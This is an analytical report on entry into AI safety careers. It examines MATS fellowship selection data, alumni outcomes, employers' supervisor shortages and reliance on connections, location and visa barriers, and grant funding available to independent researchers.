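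MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the number of completed applications but not the number of places. As a rough substitute for places, the table below uses the number of evaluations that mentors wrote, from MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* This number leaves out fellows who weren't evaluated and may count some fellows twice. Summer 2026 had no evaluations yet, so the table uses the number of offers for that cohort.

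| Cohort | Completed applications | Mentor evaluations | Evaluations as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 95 | 8.0% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 76 | 8.7% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 106 | 7.3% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 93 | 7.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 126 offers | 5.7% |

A simple formula separates the growth in places from the growth in competition:

change in admission rate = growth in places ÷ growth in applications

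Between summer 2024 and summer 2026, the number of places at MATS grew by about 33% and applications grew by about 87%. The admission rate therefore fell from 8.0% to 5.7%.

But the last row may not be comparable with the others. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) shortened the application so that most people could finish it in one or two hours. The total for that cohort includes people who failed the first stage and several hundred who never listed a referee, which applicants do at the second stage, so it seems to include everyone who sent in the first form. In summer 2025, MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage but 4.3% of those who sent in the first form. With about 100 places, that means roughly 2,300 people sent in the first form, slightly more than in 2026. The surge in 2026 may therefore be mostly a change in what MATS counted. As a share of people who sent in the first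 form, admissions rose from 4.3% to 5.7% between the two summers.

Over a longer period, competition has clearly grown. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, the first time anyone could apply. A press claim that applications rose roughly 20-fold in three years is about right for MATS between 2022 and 2025. An earlier MATS survey reached 72 alumni of its first four programmes, 46% of the total, which implies about 157 people, or 39 per programme. If summer 2022 had 39 places and accepted 33% of applicants, about 118 people applied, compared with 2,300 three years later. Places grew about 2.6-fold over the same period, so an applicant's chances fell by a factor of nearly eight. The press claim doesn't fit the years since 2024, when completed applications less than doubled.

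The number of places across the field has grown as well. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Kidd, who describes MATS as supporting 100 fellows twice a year, planned to raise this to 120 and add a third yearly cohort, at a cost of $40,800 per extra fellow. Three cohorts of 120 would give MATS 360 places a year instead of 200. Applicants can now send the same project and CV to half a dozen programmes, whereas someone rejected by MATS in 2022 had few others to try. A person's chance of getting into any programme may therefore have fallen less than MATS's admission rate.

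Competition is growing outside AI safety too. According to Times Higher Education's *MSCA reports 20 per cent jump in doctoral network applications* (2026), applications for the European Research Council's starting grants rose 60%, and the projected success rate is 4.8%. That is close to MATS's 5.7%, but the council's applicants have doctorates and research records. Anyone can apply to MATS in an afternoon, so a prepared applicant's chances there are probably a good deal better than 5.7%.

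### The summer 2026 funnel

Until summer 2026, each MATS stream (a mentor or small group of mentors with a research topic) reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added in the cohort before. That summer MATS moved the early stages to a central process that relied heavily on AI. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Share of previous stage |
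|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Had a test, an interview or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

At the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a language model removed those who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the second-stage materials, and the grades determined who reached the third stage. Most people left the process at the second stage. Some of these 1,187 people had probably given up rather than been rejected, since at least 200 people passed the first stage but listed no referee. At the third stage, applicants chose streams, and the mentors in each stream ranked the people they wanted.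 MATS made offers to 126 of the ranked applicants and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

MATS writes that streams ranked about 30% of the applicants who reached the third stage, but the correct figure is 23.5% (189 of 804). It also describes the theory and computing tracks as easier to pass through at most stages than the empirical track, which covers experiments on models. Yet 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical track received offers, compared with 5.2% for theory and 2.2% for computing. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

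For the empirical track, the second-stage grades went into a single composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before adding these up, MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose every part is graded from 0 to 4, like the total, and an outstanding physicist gets 4 for research, 2 for machine learning, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her research grade falls to 2.4 because physics is distant, and her composite is 2.6. Someone with a directly relevant research grade of 3 and the same other grades scores 2.9. The discount is defensible because 12 weeks leave little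 time to learn a new subject, but it makes it harder for the field to recruit people who could bring new methods.

The composite score predicted mentors' choices fairly well. In MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, streams ranked 28.7% of the applicants in the top fifth by score and 0.9% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of that gap arose because low scorers rarely reached a mentor. Among empirical applicants who reached the third stage, an applicant ranked by a stream had a higher composite score than one ranked by none about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

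The same analysis gives the top tenth a 60–70% chance of being ranked. That can't be right, because the figure would be at most 57%, even if everyone ranked from the top fifth were also in the top tenth. MATS also writes that the bottom three fifths essentially never reached the third stage, but between 16% and 31% of each fifth did, apparently because staff advanced some people by hand. Streams ranked 147 people from the empirical track, including about 22 from the bottom three fifths whom a strict cut-off would have excluded.

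### What went with success

The analyses also compare successful and unsuccessful applicants. The results are all associations, so they don't prove that any particular advantage got anyone in.

In MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, the largest difference in ranking rates was between applicants with and without a referee at an AI safety organisation. Streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with such a referee and 7.2% of the rest. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rest include 412 people with no recorded referee, of whom streams ranked only three. Excluding them raises the 7.2% to 8.9%, but applicants with a safety referee were still more than twice as likely to be ranked. The referee may have persuaded the mentors, or the applicant may have learned something useful while working with the referee. Applicants with a referee in academic machine learning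 had a smaller advantage (11.3% against 7.1%), and those with a referee in an unrelated industry had a disadvantage.

MATS recommends making it easier for reviewers to see which applicants have a safety referee. This seems like a mistake if the aim is to find people the field has overlooked, since they are the least likely to know anyone at a safety organisation. The evidence that the change would help mentors is weak. In MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, fellows with a safety referee later got slightly better ratings from their mentors, 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31. But in a sample of 59 fellows, knowing about the referee did not improve predictions of mentor ratings beyond what the reviewers' other scores provided.

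People who had applied before also did better. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. MATS concludes that the gap narrows substantially by the third stage, where mentors don't see the two groups very differently. Among empirical applicants at that stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants (95% interval 21.1% to 31.4%) and 14.6% of first-timers (11.8% to 17.9%). The gap therefore narrowed as a ratio, from 2.4 to 1.8, but grew from 9 percentage points to 11.

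At the third stage the two groups had almost the same average composite score, 2.51 and 2.44, so mentors apparently valued something in returning applicants that the score didn't measure. Returning applicants may have learned more about the field since their first attempt. They are also a selected group, since people who came close last time have more reason to try again, and people who can't wait another six months are more likely to give up. Reapplying may therefore not by itself more than double an outsider's odds. Still, about a quarter of the pool had applied before, so one rejection doesn't rule out another attempt.

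MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted the kinds of course, programme and organisation that applicants had been involved with, and found that this count was barely better than chance at predicting which applicants streams would rank. Agreement with MATS about which AI risks matter most was a better predictor. Applicants put a list of risks in order, and MATS scored how closely their order matched its own. Streams ranked 3.8% of the fifth of applicants who agreed least and 15.1% of the fifth who agreed most. This may partly reflect knowledge of the field, because people who have read about AI risk are more likely to know the expected answer. But it also means that someone with well-informed but unusual views may have a harder time getting in, which is a drawback in a field whose experts disagree so much.

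Applicants who used AI to write their answers may also have been marked down. MATS found that reviewers implicitly penalised text that a detector flagged as AI-written, and it recommends an explicit policy on AI use. Until there is one, applicants who know people in the programme are more likely to hear about the penalty.

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. When an accepted applicant was compared with a rejected one, both picked at random, the accepted one had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time, according to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. But among the people who got in, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. MATS takes this as strong evidence for dropping the test.

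That conclusion goes a bit too far. Only people who got in have ratings, and most of them had good test scores, so the scores varied little. Those who got in with poor scores must have impressed reviewers in some other way. This selection can hide a real link between coding ability and performance. Each correlation is also based on only 57 to 71 fellows. To find out whether the test works, MATS would have to admit some applicants without looking at their scores. For now, though, MATS has no good evidence that the test finds better researchers, and the test favours people who have time to practise.

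The rest of the application doesn't predict much either. MATS estimates that applications can explain at most about 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, although its own figures for three cohorts are 8%, 34% and 26%. Each figure comes from a model fitted to a few dozen fellows, so they probably overstate how well applications would predict the next cohort's ratings. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26. Tougher competition may not have produced better fellows, or mentors may have raised their standards along with it. Either way, many of the people MATS rejects would probably have done about as well as some of those it accepts.

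### Education and gender

MATS's table mostly shows its applicants becoming more formally qualified, although MATS concludes that they are slowly becoming less so. From summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44% (about 520 applicants) to 35% (about 450), while the doctoral share rose from 20% (about 240) to 28% (about 360). New graduates therefore faced more qualified competition over that period.

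The doctoral share then falls to 8% in summer 2026, which would be an unusually large change in six months. But the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, whereas in earlier cohorts they add up to nearly 100%. A new form or a coding error may have left many doctoral applicants out of the doctoral category. If all the missing people belonged there, the doctoral share would be 33%, and the rise would have continued. The 2026 figures are therefore not reliable evidence that MATS has become more open to people without advanced degrees.

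The results by gender are more reassuring. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the share of men and women who passed the mentors' bar, which for summer 2026 seems to mean making a ranked list, not receiving an offer. The 95% intervals are in brackets:

| Cohort | Men | Women | Women's share of those who gave a gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 8.2% (5.9–11.4) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8) | 24% |
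| Summer 2025 | 7.0% (5.2–9.4) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0) | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 9.3% (7.0–12.2) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2) | 29% |
| Summer 2026 | 8.3% (6.7–10.2) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8) | 31% |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two cohorts and a lower rate in two, and the intervals overlap in all four. Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. The data can't rule out a difference of two percentage points, which would be large relative to pass rates of about 8%, but they show no sign of a consistent bias in either direction. Partly blinding the summer 2026 review made no visible difference to the gap.

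Women's share of applicants has grown steadily, from 24% to 31%. MATS writes that the share of non-binary applicants grew too, but in the table it fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. With at most 25 non-binary applicants in a cohort, neither figure means much. About four in ten applicants are missing from the data, so if women became more willing to state their gender, their real share may have grown less than the table suggests.

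### After the fellowship

MATS advertises that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Its announcement for summer 2026 gives about the same figure for all alumni, which is a stronger claim, because recent fellows have had less time to find work. In the survey of the first four programmes, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, 49% in a job or an internship and 29% independently. Some of the independent researchers had grants and chose to work alone, but others may have been looking for a job.

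The people who didn't answer could change that result a great deal. About 56 of the 72 respondents were working on alignment, but about 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those 85 were still in the field, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably nearer the upper end, since busy people ignore surveys too. But alumni who have left the field have less reason to answer a questionnaire from an old fellowship than those whose careers it launched.

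MATS acknowledges this bias in a later survey (2025, 123 respondents). That survey's employer figures are also hard to believe. In the table, 94% of respondents from one cohort were at an AI safety organisation and 100% were at a frontier lab. The two groups can overlap, but the commentary under the table gives the share at safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, so the table probably contains a coding error.

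The same survey asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was research or technical skill, which 32 people gave, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered more than skill. The last three answers total 75 mentions, although each was less common than skill. If alumni are right, rejected applicants miss out on connections and credentials as well as training. They could learn much of the material from free courses, but a mentor's recommendation is harder to get elsewhere.

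*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids the survey problem by collecting the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships. But it has a similar bias, because it includes only people who listed the fellowship on their profile, and those who moved to unrelated careers have less reason to list it. The author also relied partly on personal judgement to decide which jobs counted as AI safety, and advises readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

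Even a perfect record of alumni careers wouldn't show how much the fellowship had helped, because many of the people MATS picks would have entered the field without it. The 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group, because mentors wanted them too. In two years, MATS could ask the waitlisted people who never got a place, and the 126 people who received offers, where they work.

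## Mentors, references, jobs and location

Most fellowships last a few months, and then a newcomer needs a job or a grant. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice as many people as worked in the whole field in 2025, according to the most detailed count. Some will do two fellowships and others will go back to a degree, but many will be looking for work at the same time.

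Few advertised jobs are meant for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were clearly open to beginners, because the title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior" or the advert asked for at most two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate a level, so the share open to beginners may be higher than 6%. The eight organisations are also only a small part of the field.

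Several of the 38 leaders in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a short course or a fellowship in addition. But they made an exception for technical AI research, which most fellowships prepare people for.

### The shortage of supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to find out what employers need. It used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and fewer were about governance. John Teichman of MATS conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which he calls a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study.

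The main finding is that too few senior researchers can supervise other people. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, and extra money doesn't solve this. So organisations look for people who can set their own research direction and be useful straight away. To find them, employers rely above all on having worked with the candidate, or on a recommendation from a researcher whose judgement they trust. They consider this better evidence than degrees, interviews or even publications. Some large organisations had supervisors to spare, but internal limits on headcount stopped them from hiring.

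The frontier labs also separate research on new safety methods from building those methods into products. Product work means making a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and people can't learn that outside a lab. Labs mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ, so former fellows have a better chance of getting research jobs.

The interviewees expected AI to make things harder for beginners. In their experience, senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, whereas juniors often accept code that somebody then has to rewrite. Within two to five years, they expected less demand for juniors who carry out technical tasks and more for people with research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing) who can direct AI systems. Most organisations still want people who can run experiments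 quickly within an existing research programme.

This may turn out to be right, but the lack of jobs for beginners probably has older causes. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found few entry-level roles among the AI jobs the organisation advertised in 2023 and 2024, before coding agents became common. Most of the jobs were for people with one to nine years' experience. The forecasts also have no track record. In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues conducted 31 similar interviews for MATS, but MATS hasn't formally checked how well the predictions held up.

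Interviews are a good way to learn how employers think and what reasons they give. But 23 interviews can't show how many organisations lack supervisors or how many good applicants they turn away, and managers may not hire in the way they describe. MATS also has an interest in the answer, since its report calls fellowships crucial for hiring and ends with an appeal for donations. However, MATS trains junior researchers, so the finding that employers can't absorb them is awkward for it and therefore more believable.

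Other sources agree, but they add less support than they seem to. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on MATS. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* is based on separate interviews, in which employers said they wanted people who could "hit the ground running", but BlueDot is also a training provider and recommends its own course as the first step.

For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers applied to mentor at MATS. They asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to admit 80. So there was no shortage of researchers willing to mentor. Some of them may not have been good enough. But mentoring someone for 12 weeks, while MATS pays, is also much easier than employing them for years, so the shortage is probably of experienced people who can manage permanent junior staff.

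A useful measure of this is:

juniors per supervisor = juniors (FTE) ÷ senior staff time spent on supervision (FTE)

The available figures count fellows and mentors but don't measure how much time each fellow gets with a mentor. MATS plans for at least 100 fellows and 50 mentors in each cohort, or about two fellows per mentor, according to its job advert *Program Talent Manager*. Its selection analyses give about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If each supervisor could manage three juniors (an invented number), employing 2,000 former fellows would take 667 supervisors, more than all the technical researchers in the 2025 headcount.

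### Why connections matter so much

Suppose an organisation is considering a junior researcher who will do well with probability p. If she does well, the organisation gains V months of useful work. If she doesn't, it loses C months of senior staff's time. Hiring her is worthwhile if:

pV > (1 − p)C, which means p > C ÷ (V + C)

Suppose V is 12. When senior staff have time to spare, they might lose 3 months to a bad hire, so the organisation should take anyone with more than a 20% chance of doing well. When they are overstretched, they might lose 12 months because a bad hire delays everyone else's projects, and the threshold rises to 50%. The same stranger, with a good CV and a 35% chance of doing well, would get the job in the first case but not in the second.

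A reference can help her, but only if it comes from someone the employer knows to be selective. If a researcher known to the employer recommends 60% of the people who would do well and 20% of those who wouldn't, their recommendation raises her chance of doing well from 35% to about 62%, and she gets the job. A recommendation from a professor who recommends 95% of the good candidates and 90% of the bad ones would raise it only to 36%. Employers told MATS that academic references are of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. The professor may be the better judge of research, but the employer can't tell that from the reference.

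Candidates have to work with one of the few people whose recommendation counts, usually by getting into a fellowship. MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. Applicants who already have a referee at a safety organisation are more likely to get in. This makes the field hard to enter without knowing anyone, even if nobody in the chain requires a degree or favours their friends.

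This may be fairer than requiring a doctorate, since anyone can apply to a fellowship, and winning a mentor's respect takes months instead of years. But it's clearer how to get a degree. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruiters. One of the professionals complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Most of the professionals had responded to an earlier article about problems with hiring, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented in the sample.

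Individual experiences vary. One senior professional in that study went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. An independent researcher, working with one collaborator and advised only by people in other fields, got a security paper into a peer-reviewed workshop after eight months of work. Another newcomer, who had worked on products at large technology companies, applied unsuccessfully to two frontier labs and several other organisations, but strangers in online AI communities gave her useful criticism. These cases show what can happen to people without connections, but they don't show how often it happens.

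### Is the field insular?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field's researchers, funders and lab staff form a single social circle. They live and work in the same few places, mostly the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and many of them are friends, housemates or partners. METR tests frontier labs' models, and its founder and several of its researchers used to work at those labs. The article acknowledges that people generally handle these conflicts of interest in good faith, but argues that such a close circle risks mistaking groupthink for truth. Transformer is itself close to this circle, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the field's largest.

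Insularity may also affect which research gets done. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. If he is right, a newcomer with a different idea will have more trouble finding a mentor, and therefore a reference.

The usual reply is that vetting strangers takes time that the field doesn't have. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose people for his team, told Transformer that someone he already knows is much easier to take on, but with a stranger "now I have to vet you". Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. He was talking about slow conferences, but people who think this way probably have little patience for slow recruitment too.

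Reading applications is not the most time-consuming part of hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes an organisation that received 670 applications for one job. At the reading speeds the article mentions, from 30 seconds to five minutes per application, one person could read them all in 6 to 56 hours. Large programmes need much more time. GovAI's *Hiring Associate*, an advert from an AI governance institute, describes finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. Reading those would take 1,250 hours at five minutes each.

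Leaving a job empty also does harm. Some employers say they would rather leave a job empty than risk a bad hire, and several of the professionals contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks when it awards grants. An organisation that expects a crisis within a few years has to count a six-month vacancy as a loss. The reply therefore justifies a quick first screening but not a long search for someone familiar.

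### Evidence from open calls and work trials

In 2018, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a funder and not a research group, tried to recruit analysts more widely. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how it advertised through a podcast, social media, university departments and personal messages. After a CV screen, applicants took three paid remote work tests, which staff graded blind. The next stage was an interview, and 12 people then did a three-month trial. The organisation hired four of the 12, and another applicant whose tests were so good that a trial seemed unnecessary. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team*, it normally used blind tests before any interview, which made the process unusually long.

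Of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, 90% had heard of the job from several sources in the organisation's existing networks, and none came from cold outreach. Personal connections and community sources brought in the most applications to a fellowship run by the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). The Effective Altruism Foundation also found its most promising candidates through its own networks and the wider community.

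This seems to support employers who rely on their networks, but Muehlhauser doesn't report what share of all applicants came through those networks. If that share was also 90%, people in the networks did no better than anyone else. He also suspects that one of the tests unduly rewarded people who already knew certain ideas. Hearing about a job through a network is much easier than getting a recommendation from someone who works there.

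The trial is better evidence for the view that vetting is expensive. Staff usually couldn't tell who was suited to the job until about two months in, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could do it in less than four to six weeks. The organisation paid for 36 months of trial work, three months for each of twelve people, to make four hires, and it also offered three months' severance pay to those it turned down. But if judging someone takes two months of working together, a friend from a conference has very little evidence of a fellow's suitability compared with a mentor who supervised them for three months.

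Employers in the MATS study disagreed about how long a trial should be. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people. Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that four weeks is too short for open-ended research, though it may be enough for a well-defined engineering job. Trials can correct mistaken first impressions. One organisation in *New talent is coming to AI safety* found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

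Employers also asked for standard mentor evaluations that cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. These could help outsiders by making a mentor's opinion useful to employers who don't know the mentor. But the four ratings MATS already collects mostly measure one thing. *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 80% of the variation in them. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a researcher influences every score, although good researchers may simply be good at several things.

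Calibration is a more serious problem, because each mentor has only one or two fellows and an employer can't tell whether a good evaluation reflects an excellent fellow or a generous mentor. The evaluations would be more useful if they came with each mentor's past ratings and a record of how those fellows later did.

A shared test might help strangers more. An interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* recommended as a model the former Presidential Management Fellowship, in which graduates took one national assessment that every US federal agency recognised. Safety organisations could similarly share the cost of a blind work test. If 60% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people passed, a pass would raise the stranger's chance of doing well from 35% to 62%, as the trusted reference did. She would not need connections if employers trusted the test.

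To find out whether strangers get jobs, organisations could publish:

share of hires with no prior tie = hires who had never worked with, studied under or had a recommendation from anyone at the employer ÷ all hires

They should publish the same share for applicants. If strangers make up 80% of applicants and 20% of hires, a stranger is one sixteenth as likely to get a job as someone with a tie. The count also has to include unadvertised jobs, because a study of advertised jobs alone would make hiring look more open than it is. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* guesses that 30% to 50% of paid roles go to people found through referrals, volunteering or small contracts. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) also warns that many jobs never appear on a job board.

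### Location and visas

According to a comment on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 69% of the 112 AI safety and policy roles on the 80,000 Hours job board were in San Francisco (61) or London (16), and the other 35 were elsewhere or remote. The count is undated and probably several years old, so it can't show whether jobs have since spread out.

Remote programmes such as SPAR let people start from almost anywhere, but they often have to move to a city such as Berkeley or London for the next step. In the same discussion, someone from the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that it preferred its summer fellows to work in London and had taken one fully remote fellow the year before. People who can't move may become better researchers through remote training without getting much closer to a job.

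Visa rules add further restrictions. For its summer 2025 programme, MATS warned that people who needed a J-1 visa (a US visa for exchange visitors) could not attend part-time in the United States, though they could do so remotely or from the UK. This matters most to people with a job or family at home. In-person work tests can help candidates in San Francisco whom the employer doesn't know, but can disadvantage those abroad, who may need a visa and several days off work to attend.

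In Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, about 40% of all applicants needed a US visa, compared with 30% of the 58 who did best on the tests. Applicants who needed a visa were about 64% as likely as the others to reach the top group. The reason could be language, preparation or the test that favoured people who knew certain ideas. Even so, about 17 of the best 58 needed a visa at a time when the organisation found work visas fairly difficult to get. It later reported substantial progress in hiring from abroad. Employers who are willing to sponsor visas can't always get them. An advert for a job at 80,000 Hours, reposted by Escape the City, offers sponsorship for UK and US visas but cannot guarantee that a US application will succeed. The job is also open to remote workers, so some candidates can avoid needing a visa.

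Government work can be even harder for foreigners to get. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some jobs require citizenship or a security clearance. But a foreign background occasionally helps. The leaders in Barnes's survey had trouble finding Mandarin speakers and European citizens who knew about AI.

A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* objected that people who discuss talent usually mean talent in the United States and Europe, especially the UK, and that the few openings for applicants worldwide are for technical people. Employers could test this complaint by publishing:

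a country's share of hires = hires who lived there when they applied ÷ all hires

If a researcher moves from Nairobi to London for a fellowship and then gets a job there, she counts as a London hire, although she had to leave Kenya to get the job. Recording where people lived when they applied for their first fellowship, as well as when they applied for the job, would show such moves. Nationality is a poor substitute for location, because an Indian citizen at Stanford faces very different obstacles from an equally good researcher in Bangalore. Employers should also publish the number of applicants from each country, since a country with no hires may have had hundreds of applicants or none.

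## Funding

Outsiders who want to do safety research full time need funding, which can come from a personal grant, a fellowship, or a job at a university or nonprofit that has its own grant. Most of the money comes from private donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders that gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund is one of the 13, many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Even so, funding has almost certainly grown a lot.

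Outsiders can apply for only a small part of this funding. Six of the 13 funders take general applications, and they expect to give a total of $142 million. That is about three times as much as in 2025, but their share of all funding has hardly changed, from 7.5% to 7.7%. The true share open to outsiders is higher because Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also runs some open calls. However, it and the other funders give most of their grants to projects they find themselves.

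### Grants for individuals

BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, makes some of the quickest grants. Its Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000 after a 15-minute application and an average wait of five days. Its Career Transition Grants, for people moving full time into AI safety or biosecurity, generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000, with a decision in 12 days on average. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year, while five of the other funders made 511 between them in all of 2025. BlueDot's grants average about $7,200, which is enough for a small project but not for a year of research.

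The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used to let anyone apply for a grant at any time without an introduction. It made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. *The grant decision boundary*, a fictionalised list of applications that the LTFF narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a request for a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception. The fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026.

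*Closing the LTFF* says that the fund's managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and that some of the grants they liked best were legally complicated for the charity that hosted the fund. These included grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to politics. Such legal complications are an obstacle for outsiders, because a charity can pay a university much more easily than it can pay a person working at home.

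The Transformative AI Fund has taken over from the LTFF. It accepts applications from individuals and usually gives $10,000 to $150,000. It aims to answer in six to eight weeks but says replies currently take longer. It started with only about $1 million. In September Coefficient Giving closed its own programme of career grants and funded BlueDot to take over the work. BlueDot, which trains many newcomers, now also decides which of them receive career grants, so its judgement of a person matters more than it did a year ago.

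Applicants can also post a proposal publicly on Manifund, where donors sometimes fund it within days. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. It aims to respond within 21 days with a decision or an invitation to talk. Lightcone Commons, a new system in which several donors consider the same applications, expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. It stopped accepting applications for that round in August and hadn't published the results by 1 November, about a week after they were due.

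### Grants for teams and institutions

Universities can compete for larger sums. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. Individuals could apply too. The call closed on 17 May and decisions were due in the summer, but Schmidt Sciences had announced no winners by 1 November. A salaried professor can wait that long more easily than an independent researcher can. Some government programmes exclude independent researchers, such as AI Forge in the US, which offers universities about $1.5 million for one year.

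Ordinary university grants can also be slow and hard to win. According to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, hopes to at least halve its processing times by 2031 and acknowledges that some funding calls have very low success rates.

The most open government call so far was the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £1 million. According to the institute's *How to apply*, any university, start-up, nonprofit or independent team in the world was eligible. Applicants had to show that their project was relevant, feasible, new and useful, and that they had the skills and track record to finish it. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, which helps people who have never written a grant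 application. The institute planned to decide within ten weeks of the deadline but announced the winners in February 2026, more than five months after it.

The payment terms suit outsiders less well. The UK AI Security Institute pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries in the meantime, but two independent researchers with a one-year grant of £120,000 would have to find about £10,000 before the first payment arrived. The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, pays in the same way and accepts only academic institutions and nonprofits, according to the institute's *Grants*.

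Ministers promised a second round of the Alignment Project when they announced the first winners. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for the institute in October. That money may pay for more government research without leading to another funding call open to independent teams.

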